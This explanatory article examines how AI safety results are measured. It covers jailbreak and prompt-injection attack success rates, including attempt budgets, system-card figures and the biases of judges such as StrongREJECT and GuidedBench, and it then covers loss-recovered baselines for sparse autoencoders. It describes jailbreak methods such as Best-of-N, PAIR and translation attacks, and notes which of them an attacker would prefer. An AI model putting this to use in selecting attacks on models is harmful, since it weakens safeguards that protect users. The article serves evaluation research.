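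ReNeLLM ranked first at every budget, but a smaller test on newer models suggests that the budget can affect which method ranks first. Against GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReNeLLM's average success rate after 20 calls was 35.3%, almost level with TAP's 35.0%, and TAP was briefly ahead at 15 calls. That test used a different judge, so the lower rates may not be entirely due to the models.

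The results also show that the success rate per goal can be much higher than the rate per attempt. On HarmBench, Best-of-N met 81.3% of its goals within 100 calls, using an average of 42.5 calls per goal. Dividing 81.3% by 42.5 gives a success rate of only 1.9% per call.

Methods that make the same number of target calls can still differ in how many calls they make to a second model, which several methods use to write their prompts. He and colleagues count these calls separately. To reach a 60% success rate on the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call and an average of 17.5 calls to the second model, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only 7.1 calls to the second model. An attacker who fears detection would therefore prefer ReNeLLM, while one who pays for the second model would prefer PAIR. The target-call budget also leaves out prompt length, the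 price of the service and the work of preparing prompts by hand. The tests do not cover attacks that unfold over a conversation.

### Prompt-injection rates in system cards

AI companies make the same choices in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts attempts in several ways. For the company's internal prompt-injection test, it reports the share of individual queries on which the model resisted. For an outside test based on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, it reports the chance of at least one successful attack within a set number of attempts at the same scenario. For a jailbreak test, it counts the model as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, so the score is 100% minus the best-of-n attack rate.

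Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success rates by number of attempts, type of task, and whether extra safeguards were on, as VentureBeat reported.

| Model and test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, internal test | Queries on which the model resisted | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | At least one successful attack in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
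| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | Successful attack on a single attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | At least one successful attack in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | At least one successful attack in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | At least one successful attack in 200 attempts | 0% |

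OpenAI's 99.79% and Anthropic's 78.6% can't be compared directly, because the first is the rate of resisting a single query and the second is the rate of at least one breach in 200 attempts. Subtracting OpenAI's figure from 100% gives an attack success rate of 0.21% per query, which is the same kind of quantity as Anthropic's 17.8%. The tasks and attacks still differ, so the two rates don't show which model is safer.

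Even a single result can cause confusion when sources report it on opposite scales. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI's later card reports the same result as 96.23% resistance.

The two Astra figures differ by a factor of 40, and the number of attempts explains only part of that. If attacks succeed 0.21% of the time, 15 attempts would produce at least one success in at most 3.2% of scenarios (15 × 0.21%), and would reach that maximum only if no scenario had more than one success. The outside test found 8.5%, so its attacks or scenarios must also have been harder for the model. How much Astra appears to improve on GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on the test. The failure rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while the rate over 15 attempts fell from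 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about 3.

Developers have not settled on a common number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's comparison of 2026 safety documents, Anthropic's May card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 in its coding and computer-use tests. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, on a test the company has since dropped because recent models do too well on it. By September, OpenAI's Astra card gave rates at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. This is more informative than a single score, but the two companies' published curves overlap only at 1 and 10 attempts.

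Summaries often omit the number of attempts. In the summary of its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, without giving a rate or a number of attempts in that sentence. Rankings can reverse between five attempts and 100, so a claim to first place should specify the number of attempts. It should also name the benchmark, because Gray Swan supplies more than one. The Opus 4.8 card uses a benchmark called ART, while OpenAI used attacks from a contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

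Gray Swan's published results from that contest use yet another count. Dziemian (2026) reports each model's rate over all attempts in a round with 464 participants, 13 models and more than 272,000 attacks. This pooled rate gives the most weight to the targets that people attacked most. If participants move on once they succeed, those will tend to be the hardest targets. For example, if one target is broken on the first attempt and another withstands 99 attempts, the pooled rate is 1%, even though attackers broke half of the targets.

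## Attack success rate: how success is judged

An attack success rate depends on which responses a judge counts as successes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 responses and the same instructions to eight language models, which labelled each response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Across the eight models, the share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, and the share labelled as anything except a refusal from 38.4% to 61.4%. A paper could report either share as its attack success rate, so the same responses could produce a figure as low as 1% or as high as 61%.

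### Success tests since 2022

| Test | What counts as success | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | No phrase such as "I cannot" appears | Counts nonsense and off-topic replies |
| Toxicity or moderation classifier | The text looks harmful | Misses harmful answers in neutral language |
| Classifier trained on jailbreaks | The response is an example of the requested behaviour | Flags some harmless responses |
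| General model as judge | Whatever the judge's instructions specify | Varies with the model and the instructions |
| Rubric | The response is useful to an attacker | Can reward a convincing answer that is false |

The search for refusal phrases is the oldest of these tests. Early studies counted a response as a success if it did not begin with a phrase from a fixed list of refusals, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). The test takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same response, but it is often wrong. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared it with a GPT-4 judge on 100 responses that three experts had labelled. The phrase search agreed with the experts on 62% of the responses, while GPT-4 agreed with them on 92%. The phrase search counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes,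 against 4.8% for GPT-4. Each missed 13.2% of the real successes.

Researchers now advise against judging success by searching for refusal phrases, but many well-known results depend on this test. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak papers published since 2022 that were highly cited or appeared at leading conferences. (Generation Exploitation is by a different Huang.) They write that most of the papers search for refusal phrases, but their table shows that just under half used a keyword search of some kind, and most of those also used a second test. GPT judges were about as common as keyword searches, but the papers used different models and versions.

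Judges of the same type can also apply different definitions of success. HarmBench's 2024 classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2, decides whether a response is an instance of a described behaviour. The judge in the JailbreakRadar benchmark requires that a response is relevant, adds something to the prompt, and either provides some of the requested information or expresses willingness to do so. JADES, a newer judge, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

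In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). It scores each response for legitimization (roughly, presenting the harm as acceptable) and enablement (helping someone cause it), and the threshold for a violation depends on the type of harm. Several models judge each response, and the researchers calibrated this panel against human labels. They still found that the model judges tended to flag safe responses as unsafe, and they dropped one of their twelve attacks from the analysis because the judges could not handle it.

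### StrongREJECT and a false consensus

By early 2024, many papers reported that their jailbreaks worked almost every time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that much of this agreement came from the shared mistake of counting any response without an explicit refusal as a success.

Souly and colleagues began with a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The paper's example was a truncated response that appeared to give bomb-making instructions. When they tried to reproduce the result, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested later shows the same pattern.

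StrongREJECT consists of 313 forbidden requests in six categories and a judge that scores the responses. The researchers chose requests that the main providers' models refused and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so that answers would be easy to check. The judge first decides whether the model refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score is

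(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a willing but useless reply that gets the lowest rating for both qualities.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, and used the median rating for each response. The table compares several judges with those ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human raters' ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

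| Judge | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

All the judges scored the same responses, so the gap of 0.48 must come from the test itself. Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o, and most scored far lower than the papers that introduced them had reported. This is weaker evidence of a lenient test, because many of the models and requests also differed.

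The models were still easy to break, even though most single jailbreaks had low average scores. An attacker who could try every jailbreak and keep the best response to each request would average at least 0.95 on all three models.

The rates are inflated partly because jailbreaks can make a model more willing to answer but less able to do so. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety restrictions, which was willing to answer with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. A phrase search detects that a model is more willing to answer but not that it is less able to, so it overstates the success of these jailbreaks most.

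Later tests of StrongREJECT have been mostly favourable. Mu ran six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, with 89.5% and 93.0% accuracy. JADES came first with 92.3% and 95.2%, although its developers had also created the first set.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. The researchers collected 6,642 attack outputs that a smaller, trained version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper prints the two percentages the other way round. The two findings are compatible because a judge that is accurate on a typical sample can still be wrong about most of what it flags when real successes are rare. Some of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts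 per request, and a judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses would produce 300 false alarms in 10,000 of them.

The study also reports that four other judges did little better than chance. They were tested only on outputs that StrongREJECT had already rated as successful attacks. These are probably harder to judge than average, so the result does not measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary responses.

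Researchers now use the name "StrongREJECT" for different calculations. The original benchmark reports an average score. Schwinn and colleagues count a response as harmful if it scores above 0.5, as Nguyen and colleagues did with a similar rubric. If four responses score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, the average is 0.55, but 25% score above the threshold.

### GuidedBench and partial credit

StrongREJECT uses the same rubric for every request, so the judge still has to decide what a useful answer would contain. *GuidedBench* (ICLR 2026) supplies a separate list of points for each of its 200 questions. The lists average 4.3 points, each of which is either something a useful answer must name or a step it must explain. The judge only checks whether each point is present. A response's score is the share of points it contains, and the success rate is the average of these scores.

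GuidedBench tested ten jailbreak methods. Some had reported success rates above 90% on earlier benchmarks, but the highest average on GuidedBench was about 30%. GuidedBench rewrote most of the questions, partly to remove those that models would answer without a jailbreak, and its success rate gives partial credit. A rate of 30% could mean that 30% of the answers were complete and the rest empty, or that every answer contained 30% of the required points. Neither case is comparable with a claim that 90% of goals were met.

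The paper compares several judges on the same questions and methods, which gives a better estimate of the judge's effect. The table shows five of the ten methods.

| Jailbreak method | GuidedBench | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 30.1% | 73.1% | 68.0% |
| SCAV | 27.6% | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| PAIR | 14.6% | 57.2% | 29.9% |
| TAP | 8.4% | 36.5% | 12.6% |
| FSJ | 0.8% | 10.7% | 36.3% |

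In this comparison, the judge called "HarmBench" is DeepSeek-V3, a general model given HarmBench's instructions, and not the trained classifier that most people associate with the name.

The gap between 28% and 88% for SCAV could arise without either judge making a mistake, because they measure different things. StrongREJECT measures how specific and convincing an answer is, while GuidedBench checks for particular facts and steps. An answer that explains one step out of four in detail could deserve a high score on StrongREJECT and 25% on GuidedBench. Which score is more appropriate depends on whether partial help is dangerous, which varies by request.

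Some of the gap comes from judging errors. *GuidedBench* collected responses that had failed in obvious ways and measured how often each judge counted them as successes.

| Type of failed response | Refusal phrases | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GuidedBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | 88% | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| Garbled text | 74% | 36% | 11% | 4% |
| Answers a different question | 73% | 22% | 39% | 7% |

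A language model picked out these failures, and a few of them contained some harmful information, so the percentages are approximate. Two human experts labelled 700 cases and agreed with GuidedBench's judge on 97% and 95% of them, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (93%). This supports the judge's verdicts but is weaker evidence that the lists contain the right points, which six other experts reviewed.

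### Classifiers and general models against human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. One judge was HarmBench's trained classifier, and the other three were small general models given a short instruction. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. People considered about 45% of the responses harmful. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the success rate each judge would have reported.

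| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The classifier found nearly all the harmful responses but flagged too many harmless ones. The general models were usually right when they flagged a response, but they missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses. High precision is therefore not enough to establish how unsafe a model is.

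Gao tested only one dataset, one classifier and three models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Gao did not tune the models' instructions, and a better prompt might have raised their recall. The results do not show that general models make bad judges, since GPT-4 agreed with experts 92% of the time in the test described above.

Bin Safi's experiment suggests one reason why small judge models miss so many harmful responses. The judges' instructions described evasion as deflecting into fiction, role-play or an educational overview without harmful detail. Many jailbreaks ask for harmful content in those same styles, and the small judges apparently reacted to the style and labelled harmful stories as evasive. On a second set of 900 responses, Llama-3.1-8B never used the "comply" label, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them. That agreement came mostly from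 refusals, which are easy to recognise and made up 72% of the responses.

Even without the three smallest judges, the compliance rate on the first set ranged from 12% to 25% depending on the judge. The rate estimated from human labels was about 27%, compared with 17% from the reference judge on the same items, so the stricter judges were probably missing real compliance.

Some disagreements come more from the definition than from the judge. For example, if someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, the response could be labeled a refusal or an evasion. Bin Safi counted such responses as evasions, and that choice alone raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. It barely changed the compliance rate, because neither label counts as compliance.

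### How judge errors bias the rate

A judge can turn a response into a reported success in two ways: by flagging a harmful response correctly or by flagging a harmless one wrongly. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, which is the same as its recall. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Harmful responses contribute TPR × α to the reported rate and harmless ones contribute FPR × (1 − α). For one response per request, the expected attack success rate is therefore

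expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems yet distort their measured success rates differently. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. The table shows the calculation for 100 responses from each system, using the error rates implied by those figures.

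| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Judge's errors | 12 missed + 8 false alarms = 20 | 5 missed + 15 false alarms = 20 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Accuracy adds false alarms and misses together, but in the success rate they offset each other, because a false alarm adds a success and a miss removes one. For system A, the judge has four more misses than false alarms, so the rate is 4 points too low. For system B, it has ten more false alarms than misses, so the rate is 10 points too high. These errors shift the difference between the two systems' rates by 14 points, and a larger test would not remove that shift.

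If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both systems, the reported difference would equal (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 12. The judge would understate the difference but still rank the systems correctly on average, provided that its TPR exceeded its FPR.

Error rates often differ in practice. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, and a person checked the judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of responses. The verdicts concerned unsafe behaviour in general rather than jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies.

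| | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11 points |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20 points |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 4.5% | 16.5% | 12 points |

Memory made the agents less safe, but the judge nearly doubled the apparent effect. The judge caught at least 95% of the unsafe responses in both conditions, so checking only its recall would not have revealed the exaggeration.

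A target model's style can also affect the error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Gao found that adding one refusal sentence before a harmful answer caused the opposite error, reversing between 39% and 88% of the small general models' correct verdicts. A model that apologises and then complies could therefore look safer than one that simply complies.

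In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), agreement between a judge and human checkers was lowest for the models with the highest attack success rates (correlation of −0.96 across 12 models). These models were also small and produced the most unclear replies, so the study can't show which of these traits caused the disagreement. The result is still a reason to check a judge on each model separately instead of relying on one overall accuracy figure.

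### Whether rankings survive a lenient judge

A paper that introduces a new attack usually needs to show only that the attack beats older ones. According to the formula, a lenient judge would leave the ranking of attacks unchanged if its error rates were the same for every method, and the exact success rates would then matter less. The evidence suggests that error rates are roughly equal across methods for some judges but differ widely for others.

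In the StrongREJECT study, the phrase search had a rank correlation of −0.39 with human raters, so it tended to favour the jailbreaks that people considered less effective. On GuidedBench, it almost reversed the order of the methods that work without access to a model's internals. This is what one would expect if jailbreaks that suppress refusals also make answers worse.

More capable judges agree more closely. All the model-based judges in the GuidedBench comparison ranked SCAV and AutoDAN in the top two, though not all in the same order. Across all ten methods, the other judges' rankings correlate with GuidedBench's at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, but an individual method's rank can still change a lot between judges. FSJ ranks last under GuidedBench and StrongREJECT but fifth under HarmBench's instructions.

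Comparisons between languages can also be stable across judges. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge about 3,150 responses from one model in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 13% of the responses unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 15%, and both found the largest number of unsafe responses in Swahili and the smallest in English. But newer judges do not always agree. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent safety classifiers gave success rates that differed by about 30% for each of two target models.

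Attack rankings are least reliable when the attacks generate different numbers of responses, because each extra response gives the judge another chance to count a failure as a success. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected each rate for the judge's precision.

Even when all judges agree on which model complies less, they may be wrong. Bin Safi's two sets of responses came from different target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and all eight judges found less compliance from Gemma. In the human labels, the compliance rates were almost equal, at 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma. Those estimates rest on samples equivalent to only 59 and 33 responses, which are too small to confirm or refute the judges' ranking.

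## Loss recovered and circuit faithfulness: how the baseline sets the score

Interpretability researchers often report results as a share, such as the share of a model's performance that remains when they replace part of its inner workings with a reconstruction. They set the zero point by deliberately damaging the model and measuring its performance. The worse the damaged model performs, the higher the reconstruction scores, so two papers that damage the model differently can report very different scores for the same reconstruction.

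The usual measure of performance is prediction loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Lower loss is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activations, it loses some information, so putting the reconstruction into the model usually raises the loss. To judge whether the rise is large, they compare it with the rise from an ablation, which wipes out what the same activations convey about the text. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over many texts, and resample ablation copies them from a different text. The score is then

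loss recovered = (damaged − reconstructed) / (damaged − original)

where each term is a loss. The score is 1 if the SAE leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it does as much harm as the ablation.

### How the zero point moved

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the term "% loss recovered" in *Causal scrubbing* (2022), before it was used for SAEs. Their method tests a hypothesis about how a model works by swapping activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that a swap should make no difference, then checking how much the loss rises. Their zero point was the "randomized loss", calculated after shuffling the correct labels so that they no longer matched the model's outputs. The researchers warned that the percentage can exceed 100% or be negative, and that it means little as a fraction.

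One of Redwood's experiments shows why the warning matters. A small model had learned to decide whether a string of parentheses was balanced, with a loss of 0.0003. The randomized loss was 4.30. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis gave a loss of 1.22 and so scored 72%. But because 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored the string and always answered "26% likely" would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87%. The randomized loss is so high because the model is very confident, and a confident answer adds a large loss when shuffling matches it with the wrong label.

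Redwood changed the baseline that counts as 0% within the same series of posts. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. Running only those heads on a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the first hypothesis recovered 35% of that increase. The post refers to the appendix for the definition of the percentage, but the appendix defines it using the loss on shuffled labels. If shuffling had raised the loss to 5, for example, the same hypothesis would have scored 99%.

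Anthropic's 2023 work on dictionary learning, which made SAEs popular, used zero ablation. The SAE reconstructed the activations of the MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately, in a one-layer model. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing them did, so the team reported that the SAE recovered 79% of the loss. A larger SAE recovered 94.5%. A score of 0% had a clear meaning here because it corresponded to the same model without its MLP. The team still urged caution, partly because each further percentage point probably requires many more features.

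*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) then applied Anthropic's definition to larger models and to more places inside them, including the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. This kept the formula but changed what it measured, because zeroing an MLP removes one contribution to the running total, while zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has worked out so far, including which words it has read.

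### One sparse autoencoder, three scores

Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. Zero ablation at the same place gives a loss of 13, and mean ablation gives 7.

| Definition | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation baseline | (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) | 0.91 |
| Mean-ablation baseline | (7 − 3) / (7 − 2) | 0.80 |
| No ablation: 2 − (reconstructed / original) | 2 − (3 / 2) | 0.50 |

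The last formula comes from a February 2026 post, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*. The formula gives 1 if the loss does not change and 0 if it doubles. The post calls the formula nonstandard and tells readers not to compare its values with those in other papers without converting them.

Equal scores can be as misleading as different ones. If a second SAE on this model scores 0.80 with a zero-ablation baseline, its loss is 13 − 0.80 × 11 = 4.2. A reader who compared this score directly with the 0.80 in the table would treat losses of 4.2 and 3 as equally good.

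Zero ablation also lets an SAE with no active features score well above 0. Most SAEs add a fixed vector to their output, so such an SAE can still output something close to the average activation. In the example, its loss would be about 7, and its score would be (13 − 7) / (13 − 2) = 0.55. With a mean-ablation baseline it would score about 0, which is one reason Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider mean ablation easier to justify.

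Mean ablation depends on which texts researchers use to compute the mean, and two teams may choose differently. It can also lower the loss instead of raising it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this in one late attention layer of Google's Gemma-7B, using text that differed from the model's training data. The denominator of the formula is then negative, so an SAE that does more harm gets a higher score.

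*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing the activations with the constant that gives the lowest loss. No other constant, including zero and the mean, can give a lower loss, so this baseline gives the strictest score of the three. If the best constant in the example gave a loss of 5, the SAE would score (5 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 0.67.

### The effect of location

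Even with the same type of ablation, the zero point depends on where in the model the SAE is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the loss after zeroing different parts of Gemma-7B, whose original loss was 2.543. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures for layer 20.

| Part set to zero | Loss after zeroing | Score of an SAE that raises the loss by 0.02 | Rise in loss that scores 0.90 |
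|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2.573 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| MLP output | 2.688 | 0.86 | 0.015 |
| Residual stream | 19.589 | 0.999 | 1.70 |

A score of 0.90 therefore allows more than 500 times as much damage in the residual stream as in the attention output. The layer also matters, since zeroing the MLP output raised the loss to 26.1 at layer 27, compared with 2.69 at layer 20.

Some of these baselines have a higher loss than uniform guessing. Gemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 12.5. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 gives a loss of 30.4, because the damaged model assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. With zeroing as the baseline, uniform guessing would recover 64% of the loss.

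### Averaging in the code

Two teams that agree on the ablation and the location can still average differently. One may compute a score for each text and average the scores. The other may average the losses first and compute one score from the averages. Take two texts:

| | Original | Reconstructed | Zero-ablated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.50 |
| Text 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 | (11 − 2) / (11 − 1) = 0.90 |
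| Average of the losses | 1 | 2 | 7 | (7 − 2) / (7 − 1) = 0.83 |

The average of the two scores is 0.70, while the score from the averaged losses is 0.83. The SAE raised the loss by the same amount on both texts. Averaging the losses gives more weight to text 2 because ablation raised its loss more. Averaging the scores weights the texts equally but is unstable. If ablation barely changes the loss on one text, that text's score has a denominator near zero and can dominate the average.

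AI Safety Foundation's *Reconstruction score metric*, a documentation page for an SAE library, contains both versions. The formula averages the scores of the individual items, while the code below it adds up the losses and computes a single ratio. The page's example cannot expose the mismatch because its three items each have the same losses of 2, 3 and 5, so both methods give 0.67. Someone who reimplemented the metric from the formula would pass the same check and then get different results on real text.

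### Why zero ablation stayed in use

The researchers who used zero ablation knew its faults. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) announced their paper, originally titled *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, on the Alignment Forum. In the comments, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, asked whether there was any reason to treat zero ablation as the most relevant baseline. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by that measure, despite having a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities.

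Two of the paper's co-authors largely agreed. Neel Nanda called the zero-ablation baseline "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Arthur Conmy didn't think it was a great baseline either, and said the team had used it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. It was also easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires stating where the mean comes from.

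Nanda added that the choice did not matter for their paper, because it compared two types of SAE. The arithmetic supports this. At a given place in a given model, the original and damaged losses are fixed, so changing the baseline only stretches and shifts the scale. The SAEs would stay in the same order, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues' graphs would differ only in the numbers on the axis.

The defence does not cover comparing scores across papers. Continuity with Anthropic's figures was weaker than it seemed, since 79% for the MLP of a one-layer model and 79% for the residual stream of Gemma-7B correspond to very different amounts of damage. Conmy also published the underlying losses, which is the most helpful decision for such comparisons because anyone can use them to rescale the scores.

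### Raw loss and equivalent compute

The simplest replacement is the raw increase in loss (reconstructed minus original), which is 1 in the worked example. It needs no ablation, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues adopted it in their next paper because it allows direct comparisons between parts of one model. It shows damage that is easy to miss when the score is near 1. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, loss rises by 0.34 even though the score is 0.98.

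The raw increase in loss can also make an SAE look better than it is. Zeroing the attention output at layer 20 raises Gemma's loss by only 0.03, so an SAE that captured nothing there would still have a small raw increase. Its score against an ablation baseline, however, would be low. The two figures complement each other, and a reader can compute both from the original, reconstructed and damaged losses.

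It is also hard to know whether a rise in loss of, say, 0.2 is serious. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Leo Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) convert the loss of the model containing the SAE into the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the zero-ablation formula. But with that SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

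Both figures describe the same SAE. They differ so much because the last small reductions in loss take the most compute. If zeroing the residual stream raised GPT-4's loss by 10, for instance, the missing 1.8% would be a rise of 0.18. That is small compared with 10, but it would correspond to a tenfold difference in training compute.

Equivalent compute has practical drawbacks. In the forum discussion, Conmy objected that calculating it takes a lot of compute because it requires knowing the losses of smaller models, and Nanda objected that it is difficult to estimate precisely. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one and that many model families already include them. That is true for a developer, but an outsider studying a model cannot do the calculation if no smaller models from the same family have been published. Equal loss also does not guarantee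 equal abilities. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may still know facts that a smaller model with the same loss never learned, and fail at things the smaller model does well.

Another limitation of every measure based on average loss is that a reconstruction's better predictions for some tokens can cancel out its worse predictions for others. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured KL divergence, which compares the model's full set of predicted probabilities with and without the SAE, so any change counts against the reconstruction. Redwood had considered comparing full distributions but decided against it, reasoning that researchers would then have to explain random noise in the model's behaviour as well as what makes it perform well.

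*How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* suggests reporting a "performance hit", which is the rise in loss from using the SAE divided by the rise from mean ablation. In the worked example it is 1/5 = 0.20, or one minus the mean-ablation score of 0.80. The post treats mean ablation and switching off all the SAE's features as nearly the same baseline. This is reasonable if the SAE's fixed vector is close to the mean, but otherwise the two baselines can differ.

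### Definitions in recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses several definitions. Gao and colleagues report the raw increase and equivalent compute, and give the zero-ablation score only in a footnote. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) directly compares the loss with the SAE inserted to the original loss, and cites the 10% compute figure to show how large the gap can be. The February 2026 post divides by the original loss. According to the post, the standard score in SAELens, a shared software library for SAEs, uses zero ablation.

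The post also reports explained variance, another common score, which compares activations instead of loss. Its formula has the same form: 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the baseline's, where the baseline reconstruction is always the mean activation. The post's SAEs have eight active features and were trained on the middle layers of two Pythia models.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
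|---|---|---|
| SAE's squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Baseline's squared error per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Explained variance | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Rise in prediction loss | 66% | 77% |

The larger model's SAE had almost four times as much squared error, but its explained variance was higher because the baseline's error was 18 times as large. A paper that reported only explained variance would make the larger model's reconstruction look nearly perfect.

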